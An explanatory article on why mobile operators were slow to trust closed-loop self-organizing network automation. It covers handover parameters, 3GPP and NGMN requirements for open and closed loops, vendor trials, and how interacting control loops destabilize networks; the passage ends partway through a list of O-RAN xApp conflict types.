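# Why telecom operators were slow to trust closed-loop self-organizing network automation

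## What does a self-organizing network do, and what does it mean to close the loop?

Self-organizing network (SON) software automatically configures, optimizes and repairs a mobile network. It works mainly on the radio access network (RAN), the base stations and their software that connect phones to the network. The 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), which writes the technical standards for mobile networks, added SON to them in 2008, together with the first version of the fourth-generation technology LTE. SON was meant to limit costs for operators, the companies that run mobile networks. According to 3GPP's *Self-Organizing Networks (SON); Concepts and requirements* (2008), operators would probably need more base stations than before to cover the same area, and they wanted more freedom to choose between vendors. Automation would limit the manual work these changes created.

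The software can run in open loop, where it proposes a change and a person must approve it, or in closed loop, where it makes the change without waiting for approval. Operators asked for the automation, yet many kept the approval step for years. To understand what they hesitated over, it is easiest to start with the work engineers did before the software arrived, and still do in many networks.

### Cells, handovers and the numbers behind them

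A cell is the area and radio channel served by one sector of a base station. When a phone moves out of a cell's reach, the network transfers its connection to another cell in a process called a handover. Ghoshal, Khan and colleagues (2025) describe the sequence in *Handover Configurations in Operational 5G Networks*. When the phone connects to a cell, it receives a configuration that specifies what to measure and when to report. It then measures the signals of its serving cell and the neighbouring cells. When the measurements meet one of the configured conditions, the phone sends a report, and the network decides whether to move the connection.

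Handovers happen without human approval because even a small network performs far too many for people to approve each one. Engineers have traditionally chosen the thresholds, margins, offsets and timers in the handover conditions. Much SON software changes these configuration parameters.

3GPP standardizes the conditions but leaves the values to each operator. Ghoshal and colleagues drove more than 15,000 km across the United States between August 2022 and November 2024 and recorded 48,426 handovers on the networks of Verizon, T-Mobile and AT&T. They found tens of different values for some 4G parameters. Depending on the operator, between 69% and 87% of phones' reports led to no handover, which the researchers attributed to overly aggressive settings.

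To judge a setting, engineers first look at key performance indicators (KPIs), which are measured network statistics such as the dropped-call rate. Base stations count events, and the operations support system (OSS), the software an operator uses to monitor and configure its network, collects the counts. These datasets can be large. *From Data to Deployment* (2026), a review of the data used in network tuning, mentions one with more than four years of daily logs from 412 4G base stations.

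A cell's overall dropped-call rate does not show where in the cell calls drop. To find out, engineers have long relied on drive tests, in which a vehicle carries measuring phones and radio scanners along a set route. *Mobile Coverage Analysis using Crowdsourced Data* (2025) describes drive tests as precise, controllable and repeatable, but much more expensive than collecting data from customers' own phones. According to *MonTrees* (2021), operators' quality teams run such tests every day, and a single campaign can include tens of thousands of test cases.

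After the measurements, an engineer changes a value, waits, and checks the statistics again. Illian, Khalili and colleagues (2026) report in *Cells on Autopilot* that operators still lack a standard method for choosing the settings that steer idle phones between cells, and that engineers start from experience and proceed by trial and error. At one of Brazil's three largest operators, the researchers compared two sets of values across 15 cells and found that download speed per user in a cell could differ by up to a factor of two. The faster set had 9% fewer users to serve, too small a difference to explain a doubling. In simulations of a large area, however, the slower set spread the load between cells slightly better, so the right choice depended partly on the operator's goals.

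### The handover rule

Most handovers in the American measurements, 60–70% of them, followed from a single condition that the standards call event A3. It compares two signals, and in simplified form it reads:

**neighbour signal + CIO > serving signal + hysteresis**

Signal strength is given in dBm, a logarithmic measure of received power. The values are negative because the power is tiny, so −95 dBm is stronger than −97 dBm. Hysteresis is a margin that keeps a phone from changing cells whenever the two signals fluctuate around the same level. The cell individual offset (CIO) is a setting in decibels that makes handover to a particular neighbouring cell easier or harder.

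Suppose a phone receives its serving cell at −95 dBm and a neighbour at −97 dBm, with a hysteresis of 2 dB. The right-hand side is −95 + 2 = −93 and the left-hand side is −97 + CIO, so the condition holds only if the CIO is above 4 dB. With a CIO of 3 dB, the phone stays on its serving cell (−94 against −93). With 5 dB, it reports the neighbour (−92 against −93), even though the neighbour's signal is weaker.

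Such an early handover can make sense. The phone may be in a car about to turn a corner where the serving cell's signal drops sharply, or the serving cell may be crowded while the neighbour has spare capacity.

*Dynamic Modeling of Target Cell Location for Mobility Robustness Analysis* (2026) gives the full rule, which adds an offset for the serving cell and a general offset to the right-hand side. With both at zero, it reduces to the formula above. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobility Robustness Optimization* (2025) puts the CIO on the serving cell's side of the comparison, so a positive value makes handover harder. The rest of this section uses the worked example's convention, in which a higher CIO makes handover easier.

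The condition must also hold for a minimum time before the phone reports. *Data-Driven Design of 3GPP Handover Parameters with Bayesian Optimization and Transfer Learning* (2025) describes the trade-off in setting this timer and the margins. With a short timer and a small margin, a phone may change cells too early and switch back, for example within a second, which engineers call a ping-pong, while a long timer and a large margin may keep it on a fading cell until it loses the connection. The paper's candidate settings range from 480 milliseconds with a 3 dB margin to 40 milliseconds with a margin of −1 dB. The better choice depends on how fast the phones move and on the radio conditions at the site.

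One hysteresis value typically applies to all cells on the same frequency, but each cell has a separate CIO for each of its neighbours. A network of 10,000 cells with 20 neighbours each would therefore have 200,000 CIO values. Engineers cannot revisit all of those by hand, so most are likely to stay at a default.

### What the software takes over

Engineers usually sort SON functions into self-configuration, self-optimization and self-healing.

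Self-configuration brings a new base station into service. *Benefits of Self-Organizing Networks (SON) for Mobile Operators* (Østerbø and Grøndalen, 2012), written at the Norwegian operator Telenor, describes the process. Technicians mount the equipment and connect power and the data line. The base station then tests itself, detects its antenna and its line to the rest of the network, obtains network addresses and opens secure connections to the management system. It downloads its software and a file of radio settings prepared by planners, and after another test it starts to carry traffic. Østerbø and Grøndalen considered these functions mature by 2012.

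Self-optimization adjusts the settings of a network in operation. One such function, mobility robustness optimization, tunes the handover parameters. Its inputs include the reports that phones send after losing a connection and, as *A Tale of Two Mobile Generations* (2025) notes, sometimes the history of the cells a phone has visited. If phones repeatedly lose cell A and reconnect moments later to cell B, the handover from A to B probably comes too late, and a higher cell individual offset (CIO) for that pair may fix this. Østerbø and Grøndalen expected the function to replace drive tests and the manual processing of logs. But they did not think it was urgent, since traffic on the 4G networks of the time was light and most of the devices were laptop dongles that hardly moved.

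Self-healing deals with faults, and the standard example is a cell that stops working. In *From 4G to 5G*, Moysen and Giupponi (2017) explain that the software first detects the outage by comparing performance indicators with thresholds and with the cell's usual profile. It then adjusts the transmission power and antennas of the surrounding cells so that they cover part of the gap. *Self-organizing networks*, an overview by the engineering association IEEE, adds that the software reverses these adjustments when the failed cell returns. But Moysen and Giupponi observed in 2017 that engineers usually still fixed network faults themselves.

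### Automatic neighbour relations, step by step

Automatic neighbour relations (ANR) is the function that most clearly shows how SON replaces manual work. A base station keeps a list of neighbouring cells for each of its own cells and uses it for handovers. If a neighbour is missing from the list, a phone may drop its call even where that neighbour's coverage is good. Engineers used to compile these lists by hand and correct them whenever a new site opened nearby. Østerbø and Grøndalen counted this among the more labour-intensive jobs in running a radio network.

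The difficulty is one of identity. Each cell broadcasts a short number, its physical cell identity, which phones can read quickly. In 4G there are only 504 such numbers, so distant cells share them, and a report of a strong signal from cell number 217 could refer to many cells in the country. Every cell also has a global identity, which is unique but takes longer to read. The current 5G specification, 3GPP's *38.300 v19.3.0*, resolves the ambiguity with the help of the phone:

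1. A phone in cell A reports a signal from cell B. The report contains B's short number but not its global identity.
2. If B is new to the base station, it instructs the phone to read the global identity that B broadcasts. It may have to schedule idle periods so that the phone has time to listen.
3. The phone reports the global identity, together with codes for B's area and operator.
4. The base station decides to add B as a neighbour of A and updates the list. It can then look up the network address of B's base station and, if needed, set up a direct link to it.

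The relation is one-way, so an entry for B in A's list does not put A in B's list. Another part of the function removes outdated entries. 3GPP leaves the methods for finding and removing neighbours to the manufacturer, and it also lets the operator's management system add or delete entries. The management system receives notice of changes to the list, so the base station acts first and staff can learn of it afterwards. ANR in this form is already a closed loop, though its task is narrow and its errors are fairly easy to reverse.

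### One change, two modes

SON functions that optimize a running network repeatedly measure it, decide on a change, make the change, and measure again. 3GPP's documents commonly call this cycle "monitor, analyse, plan, execute". The second measurement is necessary because the effect of a change is hard to predict. Ghoshal and colleagues found only a weak correlation between signal strength, which handover settings act on directly, and data speed, which is what users notice.

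Suppose the CIO from the worked example is set to 3 dB for handovers from cell A to cell B. Over a week, the software counts an unusually large number of phones that lose their connection to A and reconnect in B. It calculates that a CIO of 5 dB would hand them over before the connection drops.

In open loop, the software stops after proposing a change. Under the 2008 requirements, a proposed update takes effect only after the operator responds. The requirements also describe staff who review the results at intermediate steps and start the next step themselves. An engineer looks at the proposal and may also consider things the software has no data on, such as roadworks that have diverted traffic past the site for the week. The engineer might accept 5 dB, try 4.5 dB first or reject the change. Until the engineer decides, the setting stays at 3 dB and the phones keep losing their connections.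 Later 3GPP wording also lets people choose which data source and analysis to rely on.

In a closed loop, the same software makes the same calculation and writes 5 dB into the base station. It then measures again and may calculate another value if the losses persist or ping-pongs appear. 3GPP's *MDA in management loop*, part of a standard on network analytics, places the difference in who or what makes the decision. The same kind of analysis can go to a program that acts on it or to a human operator.

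| Step | Open loop | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|
| Set goals and switch the function on | Engineers | Engineers |
| Count lost connections | Software | Software |
| Work out that 5 dB is better than 3 dB | Software | Software |
| Decide whether to apply it | Engineer | Software |
| Change the setting | Engineer, or software after approval | Software |
| Check the result | Engineer, with the software's statistics | Software; staff check periodically |

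People still have a role in a closed loop. Under a 2025 3GPP draft, a human operator may give the loop inputs such as a goal or policies. Under the 2008 requirements, staff periodically check that the network still meets its targets, and they can return to manual operation if it does not. Closed loops now also have their own standard, *Management Aspects of Closed Control Loops* (2025), from ETSI, the European standards body that publishes 3GPP's specifications.

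Closing the loop does change who is responsible, however. If calls start to drop after an open-loop change, the operator can ask the engineer who approved it why they did so. After a closed-loop change, responsibility falls on whoever chose the goal and switched the function on, possibly months earlier and without this pair of cells in mind. The 2008 document anticipated that operators would want to start with open-loop operation and move to closed-loop operation as their trust grew.

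### Where the algorithm runs

Designers choose whether a person approves the changes and where the algorithm runs. The algorithm's location determines what data it can use and how fast it can act.

In distributed SON (D-SON), the algorithms run in the base stations, and the equipment vendor usually supplies them. Each base station works from its own measurements and from messages it exchanges directly with its neighbours, so it can react quickly. Moysen and Giupponi mention response times of milliseconds for networks of small cells, where traffic changes from moment to moment. But each base station has information about only part of the network. Østerbø and Grøndalen point out that many local improvements need not add up to the best result for the whole network, and that instability is harder to rule out.

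Centralized SON (C-SON) runs in the management system and can cover many cells and vendors. It can account for the effects of a change in one cell across a city, and an operator can buy it from a company that makes no base stations. But it responds more slowly, because measurements have to travel up to the management system and commands back down over connections shared with other management traffic. A failure of the central system can also affect the whole network. 3GPP's *Self-Organizing Networks (SON) for 5G networks* keeps the basic definition of C-SON and distinguishes two levels of the management system at which its algorithms can run.

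For a long time, the difference in speed was smaller in practice than in principle. According to Østerbø and Grøndalen, SON products in 2012 often collected statistics for hours or days before changing a parameter, wherever the algorithm ran. The two researchers still judged D-SON the most future-proof choice because it copes better with a growing number of cells and has no single point of failure.

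Hybrid SON divides the algorithm between a central system and the base stations. A central program might, for instance, calculate a starting CIO for every pair of cells from a week of data, while the base stations refine the values from hour to hour. This combines a broad view with a quick response, but it still depends on the central system. Østerbø and Grøndalen found that some vendors called a product hybrid even when the algorithm ran entirely in the base stations and the management system could only set its policies, receive its reports and switch it off.

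Each of these designs can in principle work in open or closed loop, but speed limits the choice. If a C-SON program calculates new settings overnight, an engineer can review them in the morning, and little is lost by the delay. A D-SON function that responds to traffic within seconds would be too slow if an engineer had to approve each change. The operator can still choose its goals, read its reports and turn it off.

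## What did operators ask for, and what did they deploy, between 2006 and 2019?

In September 2006, seven mobile operators set up a joint company, Next Generation Mobile Networks (NGMN), to agree on what they wanted from the technology that would follow 3G. The founders were China Mobile, KPN, NTT DoCoMo, Orange, Sprint Nextel, T-Mobile and Vodafone, according to Light Reading's *Carriers Form NGMN* (2006). That December they published a white paper, the NGMN Alliance's *Next Generation Mobile Networks Beyond HSPA & EVDO* (2006).

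The operators complained that their management systems still offered "very poor support for automation of operational tasks", which left engineers to plan, configure and tune the network by hand. They thought these systems had already been inadequate when 3G launched, and this time they wanted self-organizing functions from the day the new network opened. They did not intend to hire more people, so the staff who ran the older networks would have to run the new one as well.

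### The work operators wanted to hand over

The NGMN Alliance's *NGMN Informative List of SON Use Cases* (2007) describes the manual work task by task. Engineers set most parameters of a new base station by hand. The equipment usually arrived with old software, and someone had to start the update after installation. Operators had no procedure for a complete self-test, so technicians frequently had to return to new sites to fix faults. Neighbour lists also took work, because someone had to find the cause whenever handovers failed.

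The operators considered it unrealistic to automate the choice of a site or its hardware, because that choice depends on which locations are available and on many conditions that differ between operators.

The NGMN Alliance's *NGMN Use Cases related to Self Organising Network, Overall Description* (2007) gives three reasons why operators urgently wanted self-organizing networks. In many regions, they would soon be running at least three generations of network side by side, and they wanted to do so at no additional operating cost. They also planned for very large numbers of "home" base stations, small units that customers would install themselves and could move at will. And new networks had traditionally been unstable for long periods until engineers got the settings right. 3GPP expected operators to need more base stations because 4G did away with the controllers that had each managed a group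 of 3G base stations.

These arguments for less labour don't settle whether a person should still approve each change. The 2007 description calls a process "autonomous" if a machine controls it completely, and "automatic" if a machine does a significant part of the work but a person still has a role, such as verifying the results. A self-organizing function only had to keep manual intervention to a minimum, so software that worked out a new setting and then waited for an engineer's consent could still qualify.

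### Operators also asked for the approval step

In December 2008, the NGMN Alliance published *NGMN Recommendation on SON and O&M Requirements*, in which staff from eight operators turned the use cases into requirements for vendors. For the settings that govern service quality, they wanted each operator to be able to choose whether its optimization staff would approve changes manually or the software would make the changes and report them afterwards.

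The requirements for repairing faults specify more levels of approval. The software proposes a correction, and a person confirms it with one mouse click. Management can accept or reject the correction, or approve it in advance. The operator can also permit a particular correction by default, for a limited number of occurrences, or only once. For example, if restarting a certain unit usually fixes a certain fault, an operator could let the software restart it three times and require a person's approval after that. The operators wanted a log of all these actions.

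The operators were less cautious about automatic neighbour relations (ANR). A base station could add a neighbour by itself if the management system received a report within a few seconds. The operators could also supply lists of neighbours that the function had to include or was forbidden to add. For load balancing, which shifts traffic from crowded cells to emptier ones by changing handover settings, they did not expect changes in real time. They also wanted a central management function that would let them keep optimizing the whole network manually.

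Operators included the approval step in their original requirements. The same companies that complained about manual work in 2006 asked two years later for a way to check what the software did. This makes their later caution less surprising, but it does not explain why some of them kept the step for so long.

### Trust as a condition in the standard

3GPP published its own SON requirements in the same month, in specification TS 32.500. The first requirement, REQ-SON-CON-01, is that SON must offer an easy transition from open to closed loop "as the network operator gains more trust in the reliability of the SON".

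3GPP also described how this transition should go. The SON function starts in open loop, with pause points at which it waits for staff. Staff may remove the pause points, all at once or gradually, only once the operator has come to trust the function.

After "unexpected network performance", the operator returns to manual operation and works without any intervention by the function. This puts the operator further back than where the transition began. An operator could presumably return to open loop instead, since the standard requires that mode too, but the written procedure does not include this milder response.

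3GPP specified no trial period, acceptable error rate or number of proposals that engineers should have accepted unchanged before removing a pause point. It had also decided not to standardize the algorithms in this first version, so an operator that trusted one vendor's handover function had limited grounds for trusting another vendor's, which might work quite differently. Each operator had to gather its own evidence and decide when it had enough. Release 12 of the specification, four releases after the original, still included the transition use case.

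### What later releases added

3GPP issues its standards in numbered releases, and the 2008 requirements belong to Release 8. According to *3GPP Standards Self Organizing Networks* (Toche, Cano Soveri and Korhonen, 2012), Release 8 mostly covered narrow tasks: automatically downloading software and settings to a new base station, ANR, and choosing a cell's short identity number. It also let neighbouring base stations share information about their load.

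Release 9, which 3GPP completed a year later, added handover optimization, fuller load balancing and support for switching off spare cells to save energy. Operators could now also set numerical targets for some functions, such as a maximum handover failure rate. They were supposed to weight these targets, because improving one result can worsen another. The NGMN Alliance's *NGMN Technical Achievements 2007* (2010) credits the operators' joint positions with influencing this release.

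In Release 10, 3GPP defined parameters for optimizing coverage and capacity from the central management system, and high-level requirements for self-healing. Release 11 extended ANR management to 3G networks. It also covered coordination between SON functions, and between SON and other configuration changes, so that operators could detect, prevent or resolve conflicts. Release 10 had covered such coordination only for energy saving. As of October 2012, 3GPP was planning further work on centralized coverage and capacity optimization for Release 12. By then its specifications included on/off switches for five functions, among them handover optimization, load balancing and cell outage compensation.

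An operator could thus use standardized ANR several years before it had a standard way to prevent conflicts between optimization functions. Vendors could supply their own coordination in the meantime, and some operators did not wait for the standard.

### AT&T and Intucell

AT&T was one of them. It ran innovation centres to bring new technology to market faster, and through them it met Intucell, an Israeli startup that made centralized SON software, in April 2011. Broadband Traffic Management's *AT&T Deploys Intucell SON Solution* (2012), an industry blog post, quotes Intucell's description of the software. It detects when too many users are connected to one tower while neighbouring towers could serve the same calls. It then instructs the neighbours to help carry the calls or to expand their coverage, while the overloaded cell shrinks. According to Intucell, this happened "automatically in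 real time, rather than requiring manual adjustments from human operators". This describes a closed loop that ran faster than the operators behind the 2008 requirements had expected for load balancing.

AT&T tried the software in California and Georgia. Jones, in *Cisco to Buy AT&T's Favorite SON Startup*, recounts that in February 2012 John Donovan, who oversaw AT&T's technology and network operations, reported "as much as" a 10% improvement in call retainability, 10% higher throughput and a 15% reduction in overloading. Retainability is the share of connected calls that continue until the caller hangs up. AT&T also announced then that it would deploy the software across its network that year.

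AT&T had already finished the nationwide rollout when Kris Rinne, another of its senior executives, discussed the project in a talk later in 2012, according to EE World. EE World put the improvement in retainability and throughput at 10%, whereas Donovan had said "as much as" 10%. Donovan's wording suggests that 10% was the best result in the trials, and the average may have been lower.

AT&T's decision to extend the software to its whole network is better evidence than the percentages, because the company could examine the full results first. But the commitment was small by AT&T's standards. The blog post cites an estimate by the Israeli journalist Inbal Orpaz of $55 million over four years, or about $14 million a year, which is less than 0.1% of the roughly $20 billion AT&T planned to invest in 2012. At that price, even a small improvement could have been worth the money.

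The networking company Cisco bought Intucell in 2013. Cisco put the price at $475 million in cash and retention incentives for employees.

### Vodafone's five results

Cisco then offered the technology to Vodafone, which asked for proof. The two companies ran a trial on Vodafone's 3G network in the south of the United Kingdom. It was a demanding place for a test, because engineers and equipment vendors had been tuning 3G networks for years. Cisco published the targets and the results:

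| Measure | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate in setting up voice calls | At least 8% better | 38.7% better |
| Success rate in setting up data calls | At least 5% better | 26.5% better |
| Dropped voice calls | At least 4% fewer | 6.3% fewer |
| Dropped data calls | At least 4% fewer | 2% fewer |
| 3G base stations with high voice drop rates | 5% fewer | 80.2% fewer |

The software met four of the five targets, but on the fifth, dropped data calls, it achieved half of what Vodafone had asked for. Cisco nevertheless wrote that its product had met the requirements and "smashed it out of the park", without commenting on the miss. It added that Vodafone was deploying the software in many of its national companies.

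The first two results cannot be taken literally. If 98% of voice calls connected before the trial, the success rate could not rise by 38.7%, because it cannot exceed 100%. Cisco presumably meant that 38.7% fewer attempts failed. In that case, a failure rate of 2% would fall to about 1.2%, and roughly eight more calls in every thousand would connect. If the initial failure rate were 0.5%, about two more would connect. Cisco did not publish the initial rates, so we can't tell how much Vodafone's customers benefited. AT&T's 10% improvement in retainability has the same problem.

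The 80.2% figure also needs care because it counts base stations above some limit, and a small change can move many of them across it. Suppose the limit is a drop rate of 2% and a base station is at 2.1%. If its dropped calls fall by 6.3%, the average improvement in the trial, its rate becomes 1.97%, which is below the limit. Some base stations would probably have fallen below the limit anyway, since a festival or a broken cable can push a site over it for just a week.

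Neither Cisco nor AT&T reported using a control group, a similar set of cells left alone and compared over the same weeks, so seasonal changes in traffic, new equipment or extra attention from engineers could account for part of the improvement in both cases. Neither company disclosed how long its trial ran. Cisco wrote only of "a brief period", and AT&T's trials must have fitted into the ten months between its introduction to Intucell and the announcement.

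Vodafone also used at least five functions at once, including ANR, two kinds of load balancing, and coverage and capacity optimization. The published results do not show which functions helped. If most of the gain came from filling gaps in old neighbour lists, the trial would support a fairly narrow kind of automation. Cisco did not report whether Vodafone's engineers approved the changes during the trial, which matters even more for trust. If they did, the system ran in open loop, and the good results would show that its proposals were useful but not what happens when nobody checks them.

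The trials therefore make it plausible that SON improved these networks, and the operators' later purchases are further evidence. The size of any improvement and the function responsible for it remain unknown.

### How many operators used SON

In a 2013 survey of operators around the world by the market research firm Infonetics, 87% of participants had deployed SON, according to the firm's *Mobile Operators Leaning on Self Organizing Networks to Keep Opex in Check*. This was "up 27%" from a year before, which could mean a rise from 60% or from about 69%.

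The 87% figure is compatible with operators being slow to trust automation, because it includes any operator that used a single SON function in part of its network and does not distinguish open from closed loop. In an earlier Infonetics survey, which Mobile Europe covered, the most common function in operation was ANR, which maintains neighbour lists automatically. Many of the 87% may therefore have been using little more than ANR. The leading vendors in the earlier survey were Ericsson, Huawei and Nokia Siemens Networks, all base station makers. Stéphane Téral, the analyst behind both surveys, said in 2013 that "SON's just started, after all" and that the ultimate goal was a network that needed no manual work and repaired itself.

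Téral was also surprised that some large, established operators had made SON their key tool for optimizing 3G networks, although 3GPP had developed it for 4G. They probably did so because early 4G networks carried little traffic, while 3G networks were crowded and had fewer standardized SON functions of their own. An operator with an overloaded 3G network had a good reason to buy a centralized product, and Vodafone's trial fits this pattern.

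### Narrow functions first

Operators adopted narrow functions quickly but were slower to adopt network-wide optimization. The evidence for the narrow functions is fairly direct. ANR was in the first release of the standard and became the most widely used function within a few years.

The two kinds of function differ in how easily an engineer can check them. When ANR adds a neighbour, an engineer can check whether it exists, and a wrong entry affects handovers between two cells. When a program enlarges one cell and shrinks another to balance the load, it may improve speeds in one street and worsen them in the next. The operators had recognized this in 2007, when the NGMN Alliance described every optimization as a trade-off between coverage, capacity and performance. An engineer may need weeks of statistics to judge such a change and can still disagree with a colleague, because the right choice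 depends partly on what the operator wants.

The evidence that network-wide optimization spread slowly is less direct. Mobile Europe reported that most operators in the earlier Infonetics survey still considered SON immature and unproven. Moysen and Giupponi found in 2017 that engineers usually still repaired network faults themselves. AT&T is a clear exception, going from a first meeting to a nationwide rollout in less than two years. But operator surveys and vendor announcements from this period do not show how many others let software retune whole regions without approval.

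Cost was probably part of the reason. According to *Self-organizing networks in 3GPP* (2014), an overview that includes an operator's perspective, SON's success depended on how the benefits of automation compared with its cost. A base station with ANR built in needs little extra work, but a centralized system has to connect to every vendor's management software. The NGMN Alliance had noted in 2007 that vendors' statistics differed so much that operators had to build translation layers before they could use a common optimization platform.

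In May 2020, Cisco agreed to sell its SON business to the Indian technology company HCL, and it completed the sale that October. One reason Cisco (2020) gave was that SON "requires extensive customization as each customer deployment is unique". Cisco wanted to concentrate on its core products and considered HCL better placed to do the customization.

The price was $49,999,000, according to the stock-exchange filing by HCL Technologies (2020), or about a tenth of what Cisco had paid for Intucell seven years earlier. The two prices are not strictly comparable, because Cisco's included incentives to keep Intucell's employees, and Cisco had since earned seven years of revenue from the product. HCL also still expected demand from large operators, particularly for 5G. Even so, the business would probably have sold for more if most big operators had come to depend on it to run their networks.

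## How can a closed loop make a mobile network worse?

A closed loop can harm a network even when every program in it works as designed. Two programs may change the same setting for different reasons, or one program may act on measurements that are out of date. Engineers had described several of these problems by 2010, when the first 4G networks had just opened.

### Two functions, one boundary

Moysen and Giupponi explain that mobility load balancing, which relieves crowded cells, can work by changing the cell individual offset (CIO). ETSI's *Self-configuring and self-optimizing network (SON) use cases and solutions* (2010) lists the same offset, along with the hysteresis and the timer, among the parameters that mobility robustness optimization may change to prevent failed and unnecessary handovers.

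Load balancing and robustness optimization both move the boundary at which phones change cells, the first to divide traffic evenly and the second to make handovers succeed. After a football match, load balancing might push phones from the stadium's cell to a neighbour with a weaker signal. Some of those phones would lose their connections, and robustness optimization might then move the boundary back.

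The conflict can also produce ping-pongs. Take two cells, A and B, with the same hysteresis H, and let d be the strength of A's signal minus the strength of B's, in decibels. The handover rule from the earlier example gives two conditions:

- A phone on A moves to B if **d < CIO(A to B) − H**.
- A phone on B moves to A if **d > H − CIO(B to A)**.

A phone that stands still can meet both conditions in turn if d lies between H − CIO(B to A) and CIO(A to B) − H. Such values of d exist only if

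**CIO(A to B) + CIO(B to A) > 2H**

Suppose H is 2 dB, and load balancing has raised CIO(A to B) to 5 dB while CIO(B to A) is still 0. The offsets total 5 dB, which exceeds 2H (4 dB). Phones on A now move to B if d is below 3 dB, and phones on B move to A if d is above 2 dB. A phone that receives A at −95 dBm and B at −97.5 dBm has a d of 2.5 dB. Cell A sends it to B because B's signal plus the offset (−92.5 dBm) exceeds A's signal plus H (−93 dBm). B sends it straight back because A's signal (−95 dBm) exceeds B's signal plus H (−95.5 dBm). Even a stationary phone will keep changing cells as long as d stays between 2 and 3 dB, and the handover timer only affects how often.

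Lowering CIO(B to A) to −5 dB solves the problem. Phones still leave A when d is below 3 dB, but they return only when it is above 7 dB. This 4 dB gap is the same as when both offsets were zero, so the boundary has moved without becoming less stable. *Load Balancing for Ultra-Dense Networks* gives this as the reason the two offsets are usually equal and opposite.

*Handover adaptation for dynamic load balancing in 3GPP long term evolution systems* (2013) contains a more general version of the rule. The handover margin in each direction depends on the load difference between the two cells, and the two margins must always add up to twice the margin planned for equally loaded cells. In the example, the margins (H minus the CIO) are −3 dB and 7 dB, which add up to 4 dB, twice the planned 2 dB.

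### Why the two offsets may not match

One offset belongs to A's base station and the other to B's. If the base stations come from different vendors, each runs its own algorithm. 3GPP has standardized a way for them to negotiate. A's base station can propose moving the point at which B starts handovers by up to 10 dB in either direction, in steps of 0.5 dB, according to 3GPP's *Mobility Parameters Information*. B's base station may refuse, and it can reply with the range it would allow. Under the current 5G specification, A's base station "should consider" the reply before it changes its own setting. 3GPP uses "should" for recommendations, so A's base station could still raise its offset to 5 dB after B's had refused to lower its own.

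Vendors may also calculate spare capacity differently, because ETSI left the formula to them in 2010. A cell that reported spare capacity could still refuse traffic. The survey *Mobility Management in Emerging Ultra-Dense Cellular Networks* (2020) describes 4G networks in which crowded cells push users to another vendor's cell without checking how full that cell is. The other cell may refuse the users or send them back.

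Matching offsets may not stay matched even if one vendor supplies both base stations. With CIO(B to A) at −5 dB, a phone in a car driving from B to A can't switch until A is 7 dB stronger, and it may lose its connection first. Robustness optimization would count these losses as late handovers and raise the offset. Once the offset passed −1 dB, phones could again bounce between the cells. The function might then lower CIO(A to B) to reduce the ping-pongs. That would keep more phones on the crowded cell, so load balancing might raise CIO(A to B) again.

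Robustness optimization can also attribute a failure to the wrong cell. Suppose A hands a phone over to B too early, and the phone loses B's signal and reconnects to A. A's base station reports the lost connection to B's. B's base station would then treat the failure as a late handover to A and make such handovers easier, although A's early handover caused the failure. ETSI's document warns that such cases threaten the stability of the function. In its remedy, B's base station checks whether it had received the same phone from A shortly before and, if so, notifies A's base station that the handover came too early.

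### Late and noisy measurements

A single function can make a network unstable without any conflict. Suppose cell A runs at 80% of its capacity and cell B at 40%, and in each cycle the software moves half the difference from the busier cell to the other. With fresh measurements, both cells would be at 60% after one cycle and the software would stop. If its measurements are one cycle old, the following happens:

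| Cycle | Loads the software works from (A/B) | Traffic moved | Actual loads afterwards (A/B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80/40 | 20 points to B | 60/60 |
| 2 | 80/40 | 20 points to B | 40/80 |
| 3 | 60/60 | None | 40/80 |
| 4 | 40/80 | 20 points to A | 60/60 |
| 5 | 40/80 | 20 points to A | 80/40 |
| 6 | 60/60 | None | 80/40 |

The seventh cycle repeats the first, so the loads keep swinging indefinitely even though total demand never changes. The software can avoid this by taking smaller steps. If it moved only a quarter of the difference each time, the loads would overshoot to 55/65 and then settle near 60/60.

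A function could also wait longer between changes, though one that waits a day can do little about rush-hour traffic. 3GPP lets operators set a minimum time between changes to a handover trigger to keep robustness optimization stable. A proposed correction to 3GPP's management standard gives the permitted range as 0 to 604,800 seconds (one week).

Noise makes this trade-off harder. If a pair of cells averages nine lost connections a day, chance will often produce six one day and twelve another. Software that adjusted the offset after every daily count would mostly be responding to chance. It could average a week of counts instead, but then it would detect a real change several days late.

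In *Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN*, Sinha, Dzaferagic and colleagues (2026) ran the same control program in simulation and on a small 5G testbed with five phones. The simulated load crossed the program's thresholds smoothly. On the real equipment, the measured load jumped by tens of percentage points from one cycle to the next, and the researchers had the program average its last three readings. An algorithm may therefore look stable in a simulator because the load varies more smoothly there than it would in a real network.

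Loops that are each stable alone can also become unstable when they interact. Chaoub, Mämmelä and colleagues (2021), in *Hybrid Self-Organizing Networks*, recommend running loops at very different speeds so that they hardly affect each other. They suggest that a higher-level loop should run at about a thousandth of the speed of the loop below it, or a hundredth if some instability is acceptable. If base stations adjusted a setting every second, a central program would then act every 2 to 17 minutes. These values are initial definitions, and the researchers left the full framework to later work.

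### Costs in other cells and other statistics

A change that helps one cell can harm the cells around it. In an example from ETSI's 2010 document, pointing one cell's antenna further down changes the coverage of nearby cells, and so changes the numbers of calls and handovers each receives. The settings of the channel on which phones first contact each cell may then no longer be right. Load can also spread. If cell A sends users to cell B, B may become crowded and send users on to cell C. *Data-driven Method to Ensure Cascade Stability of Traffic Load Balancing in O-RAN* (2025) models the traffic passed between two cells as depending on the load of both.

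Improving one key performance indicator (KPI) can also worsen another. *Modeling, Implementation and Performance Analysis of Mobility Load Balancing for LTE Downlink* (Escheikh, Jouini and Barkaoui, 2016) simulated three base stations with nine cells and up to 75 users moving at 60 km/h. Two load-balancing programs reduced a crowded cell's hysteresis from 3 dB towards zero. Total throughput rose and packet loss fell, but the number of handovers increased. In four of the nine cells, only one of the two programs improved throughput. When the network was very busy, the overall gain was small, probably because the neighbouring cells were also full.

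An operator that looked only at total throughput would have considered this a success. Robustness optimization has to balance unnecessary handovers against failed ones, and 3GPP's *Specification level requirements* leaves the choice of balance to the operator.

### Direct, indirect and implicit conflicts

The same problem also arises in a newer platform, the RAN intelligent controller (RIC), which hosts applications that control the radio network. Its specifications come from the O-RAN Alliance, an industry group that promotes more open radio networks. Applications that act within roughly 10 milliseconds to a second are called xApps, and slower ones are called rApps. An operator can install applications from several companies, and each company may not know how the others' applications work.

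The Alliance distinguishes three types of conflict between xApps. Adamczyk and Kliks (2023), in *Conflict Mitigation Framework and Conflict Detection in O-RAN Near-RT RIC*, give an example of each:

- **Direct:** One application assigns a user to a cell, and another immediately assigns the same user to a different cell. Only the second decision takes effect, and the first application may draw wrong conclusions about what its own decision achieved.
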